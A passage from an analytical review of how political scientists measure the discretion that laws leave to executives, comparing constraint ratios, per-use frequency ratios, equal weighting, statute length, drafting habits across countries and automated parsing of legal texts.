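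McCann and colleagues aren't troubled by this. They point out that few sections of laws contain some of these features, and that dropping the features with surprising loadings produces very similar scores. They add that there would be little need for an index if every feature loaded as predicted. The point about rare features is reasonable, but the last argument is weak, because it could be used to defend almost any pattern of loadings. The loading on *de novo* review seems to have the same problem as Epstein and O'Halloran's factor analysis, because the model is fitted to data on which clauses appear together and has no direct information about what they do to an agency.

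Averaging can also hide differences between a law's provisions. The Immigration Act of 1990 barred courts from reviewing the attorney general's decisions about temporary protected status, but allowed appeals against deportation orders within 30 days. Its score of 0.07 is near the middle of the scale and does not accurately describe the rules for either group of immigrants. McCann and colleagues partly solve this by also scoring each agency separately. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law on financial regulation, the Securities and Exchange Commission scores −1.37 and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau 1.61.

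They also compared their scores with evidence from outside the laws, which Epstein and O'Halloran didn't do in their factor analysis. In a sample of appeals court cases, agencies had to defend an average of 4.2 cases in years when their exposure was above the median, and 1.2 in other years. The causation might run the other way, since Congress may open the courts more widely where it expects and welcomes lawsuits. The comparison also tests the scores as a whole, so an index with equal weights might have predicted lawsuits just as well.

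### When equal weights are good enough

There is a respectable argument that adding up constraints with equal weights would often work. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed attempts to predict outcomes such as how well graduate students would do. Putting the predictors on a common scale and adding them up with equal weights generally predicted new cases about as well as using weights fitted by regression, and better than experts did. Equal weights avoid the errors that fitted weights pick up from accidents of the sample used to fit them.

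The argument requires each predictor's effect to have a known direction that stays the same whatever the values of the other predictors. Most kinds of constraint probably meet this condition, since another report or hearing rarely makes an agency freer. Complementary constraints meet it too, because a report that is useless on its own still doesn't make the agency freer, though equal weights will misstate the size of its effect. Exemptions are less certain to meet it, since they count as constraints on the American list but as grants of discretion in Migliorati's coding of EU laws.

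Equal weights also work better when the predictors are positively correlated, because different weightings then tend to rank cases in a similar order, and when no single predictor is far more important than the rest. Suppose that the fourteen marks vary equally and that every pair has a correlation of 0.15, roughly what the factor analysis implies. If the true weights were spread evenly between 1 and 3, the equally weighted sum would have a correlation of 0.99 with the correctly weighted sum, so equal weights would do little harm. If thirteen constraints had a weight of 1 and the last had a weight of 10, the correlation would fall to 0.80.

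A correlation of 0.80 would still let a researcher find strong patterns across hundreds of laws. It would be little help in judging how free one particular agency was, because the errors would be concentrated in the laws where the heavy constraint was decisive. Dawes could also check each set of weights against outcomes, but there is no agreed figure for the true discretion in a law. Close agreement between an equally weighted index and other indices therefore can't rule out that they are all wrong in the same way.

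Even a study of many laws can produce biased estimates if the measurement errors follow a pattern. *International Authority* warns researchers not to assume that these errors are random. A Congress that distrusts the president might replace reporting requirements with approval requirements. Discretion would fall but the index would stay the same, so the estimated effect of divided government, a drop of 0.04, would be too small. If Congress instead added several mild constraints, such as hearings and consultations, the estimate would be too large.

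Researchers can check how much a finding depends on equal weights without knowing the true weights. They could recalculate the index with required approval counting two, five and ten times as much as a report, repeat the calculation by multiplying instead of adding, and run the same regressions each time. If divided government lowered discretion in every version, that finding wouldn't depend on equal weights. If the effect disappeared when approvals counted for more, the original result would depend a good deal on giving a report and a vote of Congress the same weight.

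## Whether to count kinds of constraint or each use

The constraint ratio ignores repeated uses of a constraint, however the kinds are weighted. Bolton and Thrower (2015) objected in *The Constraining Power of the Purse* that a bill with one hundred time limits would count as less constrained than a bill with one time limit and one reporting requirement. With fourteen kinds of constraint on the list, the ratios would be 0.07 and 0.14.

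Bolton and Thrower published a later version of their paper in 2019. Franchino and colleagues cite it and a 2007 article by the political scientist Jason MacDonald as making a criticism similar to their own. In their 2023 article, they compare the constraint ratio with a rival score across several hundred EU laws and argue that the rival is more valid.

### Two ideas of control

Franchino and colleagues think the two scores reflect different ideas of how legislators control an executive. In what they call the toolbox perspective, legislators choose from a fixed set of tools, and a tool used anywhere in a law limits the executive throughout it. The matching score is the constraint ratio, with its list of twelve kinds for EU laws. In the design perspective, legislators attach each constraint to a particular provision, and they can do this as often as they like. The matching score is

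constraint frequency ratio = C / P

where C is the number of times the law uses any constraint and P is the number of its major provisions.

The early transport regulation shows the difference. It let the Commission postpone the deadline for transport documents after consulting the Council, and it let the Commission penalise carriers that kept discriminating by country of origin or destination. Before imposing a penalty, the Commission had to consult the member states concerned, which had two months to reply. Without that second duty, the Commission could have punished carriers more freely, but the constraint ratio would have been the same, because it counts consultation only once and the Commission already had to consult the Council. The frequency ratio would have been lower by 1/P.

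In some laws the two scores are far apart:

| EU law | Kinds used | Constraint ratio | Constraint frequency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two directives on nurses and midwives | 1 | 0.08 | 0.36 to 0.38 |
| Regulation creating an infrastructure fund | 7 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Directive 2013/36, on banks | 7 | 0.58 | 0.04 |

The directives on nurses and midwives are short and full of detailed rules, such as the minimum hours of training a nurse needed before other member states would recognise the qualification. These rules are all one kind of constraint, rulemaking requirements, so the directives' constraint ratio is 1/12. The infrastructure regulation contains seven kinds of constraint but uses each only about once.

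Directive 2013/36 has 551 provisions and constrains national authorities 22 times. Its constraint ratio of 7/12 is the highest in the data, but its frequency ratio of 22/551 is a little below average. A researcher looking for tightly constrained laws would therefore rank it first using the constraint ratio and pass over it using the frequency ratio.

The design perspective also allows for constraints that aren't on a predefined list. Bolton and Thrower found one in the 1961 appropriation for Latin America, the law with the puzzling score of 1.00. The text barred lending the money at interest rates that the Inter-American Development Bank considered excessive, or above the legal rate in the borrowing country. This limited how officials could use $500 million, but Bolton and Thrower point out that it wouldn't count on Epstein and O'Halloran's list, which covers procedures. Counting every use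 doesn't fix this unless coders also look beyond the list. Franchino and colleagues worked from laws that earlier researchers had coded using the usual twelve kinds.

### How far the two ratios disagree

Franchino and colleagues calculated both ratios for Franchino's 158 laws and for 276 more recent ones that Migliorati had coded. Overall, the correlation between the two ratios was 0.70 for the Commission and 0.44 for national authorities. It was lower in Migliorati's laws than in Franchino's, at 0.57 compared with 0.83 for the Commission and 0.38 compared with 0.55 for national authorities.

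Even the correlation of 0.70 may overstate how well the two ratios agree. They were identical in 41 percent of laws for the Commission and 16 percent for national authorities. One ratio is a number of twelfths and the other is a number of uses divided by the law's length, so they will rarely be equal unless both are zero. Most of the ties are therefore probably laws that don't constrain the executive at all, often because they give it no power to constrain. Agreement on those laws raises the correlation but doesn't help a researcher tell which of two constrained executives has more freedom.

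The constraint ratio was larger than the frequency ratio in 56 percent of laws for the Commission and 67 percent for national authorities, and smaller in 3 percent and 17 percent. From the 17 percent, Franchino and colleagues infer that existing studies have underestimated how much EU laws constrain national authorities. This is doubtful, because by the same reasoning the 67 percent would show that studies had more often overestimated it. Comparing the sizes of the two ratios is also risky, because the constraint ratio is a share of a checklist and the frequency ratio is a number of uses per provision. If a law has a constraint ratio of 0.3 and a frequency ratio of 0.2, the difference doesn't show that either ratio overestimates or underestimates how constraining the law is. It's safer to compare how the ratios rank laws, as with Directive 2013/36.

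The gap between the ratios grows with the length of the law. When Franchino and colleagues subtracted the frequency ratio from the constraint ratio, the difference correlated with the number of major provisions at 0.66 for national authorities and 0.59 for the Commission. Longer laws tend to contain more kinds of constraint, and each new kind adds a twelfth to the constraint ratio however long the law is. Longer laws also tend to use constraints more often, but the frequency ratio divides those uses by a larger number of provisions.

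The choice between counting kinds of constraint and counting each use could reverse a finding about change over time. Suppose the average law grows from 50 provisions to 100, the kinds of constraint in it rise from four to five, and the uses rise from 10 to 15. The constraint ratio rises from 0.33 to 0.42, while the frequency ratio falls from 0.20 to 0.15. A researcher using the first ratio would report that legislators had tightened their control, and one using the second would report that they had loosened it. Franchino and colleagues compare the scores but not the conclusions drawn from them, so their article doesn't show which published findings would change if researchers switched measures.

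### The argument for counting every use

Franchino and colleagues want to measure how far legislators intended to limit the executive. They argue for the frequency ratio on the premise that legislators choose whether to attach constraints to particular provisions, so each use is evidence of a wish for control. The constraint ratio leaves out repeated uses, so it understates that wish in short laws that use a few kinds of constraint heavily. It probably overstates the wish in long laws, because a law with hundreds of provisions is likely to contain many kinds of constraint, and each kind counts in full even if it affects a single provision. The frequency ratio avoids both errors. Franchino and colleagues add that it is a finer measure and that coding mistakes usually change it less.

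The premise that each use of a constraint is a decision is often right. Suppose a law gives the Commission two powers and requires a committee's consent for each. Legislators could have required consent for only one. By requiring it for both, they showed that they wanted more control, but the constraint ratio is the same either way.

Counting each use of a constraint works particularly well when each use takes effort or carries risk. *Lawmakers' Preferences for Bureaucratic Discretion* (MacDonald 2009) counts the amendments that US senators sponsored or cosponsored to reduce agencies' discretion in two bills. These made up 64 of the 173 amendments offered to the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 and 40 of the 134 offered to the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Senators who disagreed more with the committee overseeing an agency preferred to give the agency less discretion. Sponsoring an amendment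 takes up an office's time and exposes the senator to criticism at the next election, so a senator who sponsors five probably cares more about limiting discretion than one who sponsors one.

Repeating a clause can take almost no effort. A drafter could write "after consulting the committee" into each of ten articles, or write one article requiring consultation before any decision under the law. The Commission would have the same duties either way. In a law with 40 major provisions, though, the frequency ratio would be 0.25 (10/40) for the first version and 0.025 (1/40) for the second, ignoring the extra article. Some of the variation in the frequency ratio must therefore come from drafting habits, and nobody has measured how much.

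The claim that the constraint ratio overstates control in long laws is plausible for Directive 2013/36, which has only 22 uses of constraints among 551 provisions and so is unlikely to be the strictest law in the data. But length may also distort the frequency ratio. The correlation between a law's length and its number of uses of constraints on the Commission is only 0.16. If uses barely rise with length, dividing them by length will tend to make long laws look loose, whatever the legislators intended.

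The frequency ratio's finer scale is a weaker reason to prefer it. The constraint ratio can take only thirteen values, from 0/12 to 12/12, and in the data it takes only eight. The frequency ratio has more possible values in the 92 percent of laws with more than twelve major provisions, but the extra distinctions are useful only if they correspond to real differences in control. Among laws that use a constraint only once, for example, the frequency ratio differs only because the laws differ in length.

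A coder who wrongly records a new kind of constraint raises the constraint ratio by 0.08, while wrongly recording one use in a law with 100 provisions raises the frequency ratio by only 0.01. But frequency ratios are often much smaller, so the proportional error can be just as large. In the infrastructure regulation, where each of seven kinds appears about once, overlooking one constraint would lower either ratio by about a seventh. Mistakes also have more chances to affect the frequency ratio. If a law contains six consultation requirements and the coder overlooks one, only the frequency ratio changes.

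Counting uses has a clearer advantage when coders recognise a constraint but can't agree which kind it is. The EU list separates cases where another executive body must act from cases where it may act, and the two are often worded similarly. Franchino and colleagues suggest that merging them might help. The merger would shorten the list from twelve kinds to eleven. For a law with seven kinds, the constraint ratio would fall from 0.58 to 0.55 if the law contained both of the merged kinds, or rise to 0.64 if it contained only one. The frequency ratio would stay the same.

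### What to divide by

Dividing by the number of major provisions makes the frequency ratio depend on provisions that don't affect the executive's freedom. Suppose a law has 20 major provisions and uses constraints 8 times, so its frequency ratio is 0.40. Legislators then add 20 provisions that set benefit payments to the exact dollar. The agency has the same powers and constraints, but the frequency ratio falls to 0.20.

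Franchino and colleagues regard the link to length as a strength, since legislators choose how many provisions to write as well as how many constraints. But legislators choose the number of provisions for many reasons, such as the size of the subject or the number of groups that want the law to address their case by name. When they choose it for those reasons, the number of provisions is weak evidence of how closely they wanted to control the executive.

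The problem can get worse if the frequency ratio replaces the constraint ratio in the discretion index. Writing D for the number of delegating provisions, the index becomes

d = (D/P)(1 − C/P)

Adding provisions that neither delegate nor constrain lowers both D/P, which reduces the score, and C/P, which raises it. When C is more than half of P, the score rises at first. A law with 20 provisions, 10 delegations and 16 uses of constraints would score 0.50 × 0.20, or 0.10. With 20 irrelevant provisions added, it would score 0.25 × 0.60, or 0.15. The agency's measured discretion would increase by half, even though the added provisions delegate nothing to it. Such cases are probably rare in EU law, since even the directives on nurses and midwives have frequency ratios below 0.4.

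The formula also assumes that C never exceeds P. Franchino and colleagues say that C can run from zero to P, but a single provision might require a hearing, a report and another body's approval. If enough provisions are like that, the frequency ratio will exceed 1 and the discretion index will be negative. Epstein and O'Halloran multiplied their ratios to avoid a negative index. Counting at most one constraint per provision would also prevent one, but would ignore every constraint after the first.

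Dividing by length can undo the correction that Bolton and Thrower wanted. If their bill with one hundred time limits had 500 provisions, its frequency ratio would be 0.20. A bill with five provisions, one time limit and one report would have a ratio of 0.40, so the shorter bill would still count as more constrained. A plain total would put the bills in the order Bolton and Thrower expected. Franchino and colleagues cite a study of EU directives by Zbiral, Princen and Smekal that uses such a total, with only five categories of constraint. But totals tend to be higher in longer laws, which have more powers to constrain.

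The number of uses could instead be divided by the number of delegating provisions. If 44 provisions of Directive 2013/36 gave powers to national authorities, its 22 uses would amount to one for every two powers. If 440 did, they would amount to one for every twenty. The published frequency ratio is 0.04 in both cases. Dividing by delegations also solves the problem of irrelevant provisions, because only a new power or a new constraint can change the result. The result is undefined for laws that delegate nothing, but the discretion index is zero for those laws anyway. This approach suits the nursing directives less well, since a rule on minimum training hours limits national authorities without being a condition on any particular power.

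Any count of provisions also depends on where one provision ends and the next begins. If a coder grouped the 551 provisions of Directive 2013/36 into pairs, the directive's frequency ratio would double to 0.08. For American laws, Epstein and O'Halloran took their provisions from Congressional Quarterly's summaries, so a frequency ratio based on their data would partly depend on how much detail the magazine's editors included.

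### Constraints that cover the whole act

Gastinger and Heldt (2022), in *Measuring actual discretion of the European Commission*, separate universal constraints, which affect everything an act delegates, from specific constraints, which belong to particular delegating provisions. They therefore don't have to choose either the toolbox or the design perspective for all constraints. Franchino and colleagues illustrate the distinction with Regulation 233/2014, which governed EU development aid. Its expiry in 2020 applied to the whole act, so recording that time limit once is enough. The European Parliament and the Council could revoke the Commission's power to adopt further rules in four areas of cooperation. If they had kept that right in only two areas, the Commission would have had more freedom, so the number of uses matters.

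The frequency ratio understates universal constraints. In a law with 100 major provisions, an expiry date that ends all of the executive's powers adds 0.01, the same as a duty to consult somebody before using one minor power. The constraint ratio overstates specific constraints, because it counts them as if they were universal.

A researcher could combine the two approaches by calculating the share of the listed kinds of constraint that applies to each delegated power, then averaging those shares across the powers. A universal constraint would count for every power, and a specific one only for the powers it covers. For example, an imaginary EU law has 100 major provisions, 20 of which delegate power. The whole law expires after seven years, and some of those 20 provisions each separately require a committee's consent.

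| Powers that need consent | Constraint ratio | Constraint frequency ratio | Average per power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.020 | 0.088 |
| 10 | 0.167 | 0.110 | 0.125 |
| 20 | 0.167 | 0.210 | 0.167 |

The average equals the constraint ratio when every constraint covers every power, as the toolbox perspective assumes. The design perspective requires the average to fall when the consent requirement covers fewer powers, and it does. Adding 100 irrelevant provisions would halve the frequency ratio but leave the average unchanged. Rewriting the 20 separate consent clauses as one general clause would also leave the average unchanged, but it would cut the frequency ratio by much more than half.

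The average measures formal discretion better than it measures legislators' intent, because by design it excludes repetition that has no legal effect, even when legislators repeated themselves for emphasis. It also gives every kind of constraint the same weight and requires more work from coders, who would have to decide which powers each constraint covers as well as whether the constraint is present. When a consultation clause refers to "measures under this Chapter", for example, coders would have to trace every power in the chapter, including any it grants by reference to another law.

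## Whether a longer law is a tighter law

The constraint frequency ratio tends to make long laws look loose, but Huber and Shipan argue in *Deliberate Discretion* that among laws on the same topic, a longer law contains more instructions and so leaves the agency less discretion.

Lauterbach (2021), in *Measuring Effective Lawmaking*, describes length as the most common proxy for a law's content in research on delegation. Some researchers count words and others count pages. Part of the appeal is that every law has a length, whatever its subject, whereas someone has to read a law to calculate its delegation ratio.

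Two state laws on Medicaid, the public programme that pays for medical care for Americans on low incomes, show why it is plausible that a longer law is a tighter one (Huber, Shipan and Pfahler, 2001, *Legislatures and Statutory Control of Bureaucracy*). Both set up trials of managed care, in which patients get their treatment through an organised plan. Alaska's law, which has just over 600 words, required the health department to start at least two pilot projects, mainly in urban areas, and let the department decide which patients had to take part. The Massachusetts law has more than 3,000 words on its projects and specifies who should join, how to enrol the chronically ill and the long-term unemployed, when to refuse an applicant, and where to put clinics.

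Huber and Shipan also distinguish between words about policy and words about procedure. They argue that an official can write a required report or consult a required group and still choose the policy, but can't safely depart from a policy that the law specifies. Epstein and O'Halloran's checklist consists largely of procedures, so the two methods measure control from different parts of a law.

### The tests in American states and in parliaments

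Huber and Shipan's chapter *Statutes as Blueprints for Policymaking* uses managed care laws to study what statutes contain. Their main American test, in another chapter of the book, *The Design of Laws Across Separation of Powers Systems* (2002), is broader and covers every bill affecting Medicaid patients that the states enacted over two years.

Huber, Shipan and Pfahler published a version of this test a year earlier. They searched a legal database for laws from 1995 and 1996 on medical care for Medicaid patients, left out budget laws, cut the parts on other subjects, and counted the newly added words. They omitted Nebraska, whose legislature has one chamber, and Virginia, which passed several near-identical copies of the same bills. The other 48 states added more than 1.1 million words, far too many to code by hand.

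Medicaid was a good topic because every state runs a programme and had reasons to change it at the time. Payments had risen from $47.7 billion in 1987 to $152.9 billion in 1996, and the federal government had made it easier for states to depart from its rules. Medicaid also divides the parties, so a legislature facing a governor of the other party had reason to distrust the governor's officials.

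Counting only new words avoids a bias caused by differences in how states draft amendments. Some states reprint an entire law when they amend it, while others publish only the change. Counting all the words would make the first group look more controlling even if both made the same amendment.

A count of new words measures how much a state added to its law, so a state that wrote a strict Medicaid code in 1990 and then left it alone would score close to zero. South Dakota added 216 words in the two years and California added 277,496, but these figures don't show which state's officials had more freedom in 1996.

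The theory predicts long laws when legislators disagree with the executive, have the time and skill to write details, and lack an easier way to stop an agency. Results from the 38 states outside the South fit this prediction. When one party held both chambers and the other held the governorship, legislatures wrote more than under unified government, as long as their members earned over about $11,000 a year. For legislators paid $30,000, the estimates imply about 43,000 extra words. If the legislature could veto agency rules, the figure was about 25,500 lower, presumably because legislators with a veto had less need to settle everything in advance.

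The second test compares 19 parliamentary democracies. These countries had no issue like Medicaid that they all had to address at the same time, so Huber and Shipan controlled for the topic by using labour laws, as they explain in *The Design of Laws Across Parliamentary Systems* (2002). One pair they discuss in *Laws, Institutions, and Policymaking Processes* (2002) is a precise Irish law on sexual harassment and a German one that is much more open to interpretation.

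Labour law covers many subjects. A law on sexual harassment and a law on workplace pensions could need very different numbers of words even if they left officials the same discretion. The comparison therefore holds topic constant only to the extent that it matches laws by subject within the field.

### What else adds words

Legislators also write more words when the subject is complicated, when their drafters are long-winded, and when they give an agency more powers. A simple equation shows how these causes combine:

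L = h(t + s + g)

L is the number of words in the law. The most concise drafters would need t words to limit the agency, s words to cover the subject itself, and g words to grant authority. The drafting factor h is 1 for the most concise drafters and higher for wordier ones. A researcher who uses length as a measure of control wants to know t but observes only L.

The following laws are invented.

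| Law | Limits (t) | Subject (s) | Grants (g) | Habit (h) | Length (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog licences, tight | 800 | 200 | 100 | 1 | 1,100 |
| Reactor safety, loose | 500 | 4,000 | 500 | 1 | 5,000 |
| Reactor safety, tight | 2,500 | 4,000 | 500 | 1 | 7,000 |
| Reactor safety, loose, wordy drafters | 500 | 4,000 | 500 | 1.6 | 8,000 |
| Reactor safety, loose, many powers | 500 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 1 | 7,500 |

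The loose reactor law limits its agency less than the dog law does, but it is more than four times as long because reactors take more explaining than dogs. Comparing it with the tight reactor law removes this bias. Both reactor laws use 4,000 words to explain the subject, so the 2,000-word difference between them comes entirely from the limits.

Comparing only laws on the same topic doesn't remove the other two sources of error. Wordy drafters can make the loose reactor law longer than the tight one by stretching it to 8,000 words without changing its content. A law that gives the agency many more powers, and no more limits, is also longer than the tight one. Length is a safe guide to tightness only when laws share a subject, a drafting style and roughly the same grants of authority. The same is true of the long prompts people write for AI agents.

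Like the errors from equal weights, these errors bias a study of many laws only if they follow a pattern. They would if divided governments tended to take on more complicated subjects, or if states with divided government also had wordier drafters.

In a related criticism, Bolton and Thrower warn that measures based on page length focus on constraints and may fail to capture how much authority a law delegates. In the equation, this means treating g as part of t.

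Epstein and O'Halloran interpret length differently from Huber and Shipan. Epstein and O'Halloran divide the number of provisions that delegate by the total number of major provisions, in effect treating a high total as a sign that a law is big and complicated. Suppose one law has 20 major provisions and delegates in 10, and another on the same topic has 100 and delegates in 50. If both contain the same kinds of constraint, Epstein and O'Halloran's index gives them the same score, while Huber and Shipan's measure would almost certainly treat the second as tighter. Either interpretation can be right for a particular law, but a researcher can't tell which from length alone.

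The Medicaid data have this problem too, because one state may rebuild its programme while another changes a single fee. Huber and colleagues acknowledged that their count could reflect the amount of policy change rather than control, so they included each state's Medicaid spending per head in the regressions. States that spent more tended to write more, though the estimate was imprecise.

They also checked whether states wrote more after the 1994 elections replaced unified government with divided government, since new majorities might want new policies. They found no significant effect, but with 38 states the test was weak. The estimate was about 7,900 fewer words, but the margin of error included an increase of about 9,000.

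California's total is partly due to laws for individual counties, such as those authorising new managed care organisations. Such laws could add thousands of words without requiring the state's health officials to do anything differently. Huber and colleagues accounted for California separately and found much the same results when they left it out.

### National drafting habits

The political scientist Edward Page attacks the use of length more broadly in *Law and the Construction of Policy* (2016). Page examined the laws that five national legislatures passed in 2014, excluding budgets, treaties and minor laws such as those that name post offices, and found large differences in average length.

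| Country | Laws | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 23 | 26,002 |
| France | 50 | 13,420 |
| United States | 103 | 6,129 |
| Germany | 48 | 3,858 |
| Sweden (estimated) | 678 | 625 |

British laws are the longest in the table, but Page found that British ministers are among the least tightly constrained executives in it. British laws often let a minister make further rules "by order", generally without restrictions, and 19 of the 23 laws contained language that delegates power. American laws are less than a quarter as long on average, but they usually attach detailed conditions to the powers they grant. For instance, a 2014 law on water projects let the Secretary of the Army extend the deadline for a complex study, but only by three years and only after telling two congressional committees which of the listed factors made the study complex.

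Page attributes this partly to who writes the laws. In Britain, the government controls the drafting and the vote, so it is largely delegating power to itself. Congress delegates to an executive it doesn't control and may distrust.

Short laws can also be precise. A 2014 American law raised the price of a duck-hunting permit from $15 to $25, and a Swedish tobacco tax law specified that a cigarette between 8 and 11 centimetres long counts as two. Sweden passes hundreds of small laws a year, many of them on details that a British minister would settle by order. Dividing the same rules among more laws lowers the average length without giving officials more freedom.

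Page's averages mix many topics, so they don't directly test Huber and Shipan's claim about laws on one topic. A comparison of police laws comes closer. Sweden used a 597-word law to merge 21 county police forces into a national force. The Police Act 1964, which reorganised the forces of England and Wales, had 29,000 words. But the two reorganisations were fifty years apart and may have differed in substance. Swedish courts also consult the reports and debates behind a law, so its text doesn't have to cover every case.

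*Fragmented Political Structures and Fragmented Law* describes a comparison of more closely matched laws. In 1981 the British lawyer William Dale compared the copyright laws of Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. The rules were rather similar, but he found the British text long-winded and the others concise.

European directives allow a more systematic comparison, because they require member states to pass laws that achieve the same result. Cooter and Ginsburg (2002), in *Leximetrics*, measured the length of the national laws that carried out three directives, along with immigration laws, in 15 countries. They corrected for differences between languages using translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which takes 1,272 words in Finnish, 1,741 in English and 1,955 in Dutch.

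The laws still differed greatly in length. Britain's law on works councils, the bodies through which multinational companies consult their staff, had 20,676 words, while Sweden's had 4,668 and Norway's 509. Some of this difference may not reflect drafting style, since countries can carry out certain directives partly through agreements between employers and unions.

Countries with long laws on one subject also tended to have long laws on others. The length of works council laws had a correlation of 0.62 with the length of product liability laws and 0.74 with the length of immigration laws. The correlation was much weaker for electronic commerce laws, for which the data were incomplete.

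These correlations suggest that each country has its own drafting habits, represented by h in the equation. Cooter and Ginsburg suspect that the habits come from legislators trying to control how judges read laws. They argue that legislators write longer laws when passing them is difficult, because they can't easily overrule a judge who misreads a law. Countries that passed fewer bills did tend to have longer laws, but the sample was only 14 countries and the result was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

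Cooter and Ginsburg's data also support a different explanation. Companies could avoid the works council directive by first reaching a private agreement with their staff. These agreements were longer in countries that later passed longer works council laws, with a correlation of 0.52. The laws can't have caused this, because they came afterwards, and no legislature wrote the agreements. A shared habit of legal writing would explain both. So would the number of lawyers, which they found to be higher in countries with longer agreements.

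A measure of how complicated a text is would also reflect habit. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson analysed 59 million words and found that laws contain far more complex sentence structures than six other kinds of English writing. In their experiments with 286 people, participants wrote in a more convoluted style when asked to write an official law. Some of a statute's complexity therefore comes from people's ideas of how a law should sound, and a researcher who used sentence structure to measure the complexity of the subject would also be measuring this style.

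### Counting provisions instead of words

*Measuring Discretion and Delegation in Legislative Texts* (Vannoni, Ash and Morelli, 2020) replaces the word count with a count of sentences that have legal force. Definitions, headings and boilerplate make a law longer but mostly don't add to this count.

Their software first labels each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech. It then works out how the words depend on each other, including which noun is the subject of which verb and whether the verb is active or passive. Finally, it compares the result with a set of rules. The main patterns are these:

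| Type of provision | Main pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | "Shall", "must" or "will" with an active verb | The governor shall act |
| Constraint | The same with "not", or a verb such as "prohibit" | The governor shall not act |
| Permission | "May" or "can", or a verb such as "allow" | The governor may act |
| Entitlement | "Shall", "must" or "will" with a passive verb | The governor shall be considered |

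Parsing avoids some mistakes that simpler methods make. For example, a program that only looks for "shall" would treat "shall not be expected" as a command. Vannoni and colleagues looked for governors' duties in state laws and consistently got more matches by searching for "governor shall" and "governor will" than by parsing. They attribute the difference to false matches.

They checked the software against the 158 European laws that Franchino had coded by hand. The software's count of delegations accounted for 44 percent of the variation in Franchino's count, but its count of constraints accounted for only 6 percent, a correlation of about 0.24. In a separate check on a sample of delegations, the software agreed more than 80 percent of the time with people who hadn't seen its answers.

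Vannoni and colleagues suggest that the poor result for constraints may reflect the subjectivity of Franchino's coding. A mismatch in definitions probably also contributed. Franchino counts duties to consult and report as constraints, but the software would label "the Commission shall consult the Council" as a delegation, because it has "shall" with an active verb and no "not". Better parsing wouldn't fix this, because the rules don't take into account what the Commission is told to do.

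To measure discretion, Vannoni and colleagues add up all four types and treat a higher total as less discretion. Mislabelling a constraint as a delegation doesn't change the total, so the poor match with Franchino matters less here. But the total also rises when a law permits an agency to do something. A law with a hundred permissions would look tighter than a law with ten, although each permission could widen the agency's choices. Provisions about private citizens count as well, so a ban on parking beside fire hydrants lowers measured discretion even though it doesn't tell any agency how to use its powers.

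Vannoni and colleagues applied the measure to the laws of all fifty states from 1900 to 2000. Many states introduced merit systems during that period, which made it harder for politicians to hire and fire officials at will. After these reforms, the number of provisions rose by about 15 percent. They conclude that legislators wrote tighter laws because they had lost other means of control.

The comparison follows each state over time and allows for changes common to all states, so a state's permanent drafting habits can't explain the rise. But the study doesn't hold the topic constant. All four types of provision increased, including permissions and entitlements. Legislators trying to restrict officials would presumably add mainly duties and prohibitions, so the pattern also fits states that legislated more as their governments grew.

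In another study, Ash, Morelli and Vannoni (2022) use a count of provisions to explain economic growth. They find that more detailed laws increase growth, partly by reducing legal uncertainty for businesses. The count is reasonable for this purpose because many provisions specify what businesses may do. For the same reason, a high count may have little to do with control over agencies.

Vannoni and colleagues' study of governors counted delegations and constraints separately, and included only those with the governor as the subject. It found more delegation when one party controlled the governorship and both chambers, as Epstein and O'Halloran had found for Congress. Separate counts are closer to a measure of discretion than the total is, but they still depend on the constraint count that matched Franchino's poorly.

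### Longer laws and judges' votes

Huber and Shipan have a good reply to much of the evidence on national habits, because their American test compares laws on one programme, in one country and one language. The results would also be hard to explain if length reflected only complexity or habit. Legislative vetoes were associated with shorter Medicaid laws when a united legislature faced a governor of the other party, but had no significant effect when Huber and colleagues ignored party control.

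Another defence is that length predicts what people do with a law. Randazzo, Waterman and Fix (2011), in *State Supreme Courts and the Effects of Statutory Constraint*, used state supreme court votes from 1995 to 1998 to test whether the length of a statute predicted how often judges voted in line with their own ideology. Their main analysis covers 29,429 votes in criminal cases.

Randazzo and colleagues expected longer criminal laws to restrict liberal judges, because these laws usually favour the state over the defendant. They also expected that conservative judges could use the same details to justify the votes they already preferred. As expected, the estimated chance that a liberal judge would vote liberally fell from 45 percent under the shortest laws to 35 percent under the longest, while the chance that a conservative judge would vote conservatively rose from 60 to 70 percent. A smaller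 analysis of employment discrimination cases, where the law tends to favour liberal outcomes, showed the opposite pattern.

This supports the use of length, because a meaningless word count shouldn't predict votes in different directions for different judges. But expressing the results as conservative votes reveals a problem:

| Chance of a conservative vote in criminal cases | Shortest laws | Longest laws |
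|---|---|---|
| Conservative judges | 60% | 70% |
| Liberal judges | 55% | 65% |
| Difference | 5 points | 5 points |

As laws get longer, both groups of judges become more likely to vote for the state, and the difference between the groups stays the same. If longer laws left judges less discretion, the judges' own views should matter less and that difference should shrink. Longer laws may push judges in a particular direction, but these figures don't show that they leave judges less room to disagree.

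Short and long laws may also cover different types of crime. Randazzo and colleagues contrast a short Texas law against posing as a lawyer with a long one on aggravated sexual assault. Judges of any ideology might be more inclined to uphold a conviction for the more serious crime, whatever the length of the law.

The results for death penalty cases are more encouraging for the measure. Longer laws still made liberal judges less likely to vote liberally, but had no detectable effect on conservative judges. This is closer to the pattern expected from a loss of discretion, and the topic is narrower, as Huber and Shipan's condition requires. But there were fewer cases, so a modest effect on conservative judges could have gone undetected.

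Randazzo and colleagues' word counts also include everything in a legal database's entry for each statute, even references to earlier court decisions. The entry for the Texas assault law has 166,493 words. Legislators can't have written most of them, so the count partly measures how often courts have dealt with a law. *Checking the Courts*, a later book on the same theory, assumes that frequent interpretation by courts overrides the constraints of a detailed statute, according to a review. If that assumption is right, the earlier study treated court interpretation as a constraint on judges when it gives them more freedom.

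## Whether coders and machines agree

A computer counting the words in a law will get the same total every time, but recognising a delegation or a constraint takes judgment, so two careful people can fill in the checklist differently for the same law. If they often do, a difference between two laws' scores may reflect only who coded them.

### How people coded the American laws

Epstein and O'Halloran's coders worked from Congressional Quarterly's summaries instead of the laws. Two people coded each law independently, a third checked their work, and then Epstein and O'Halloran checked it too. The description of this procedure in their 1997 manuscript does not include how often the first two coders agreed.

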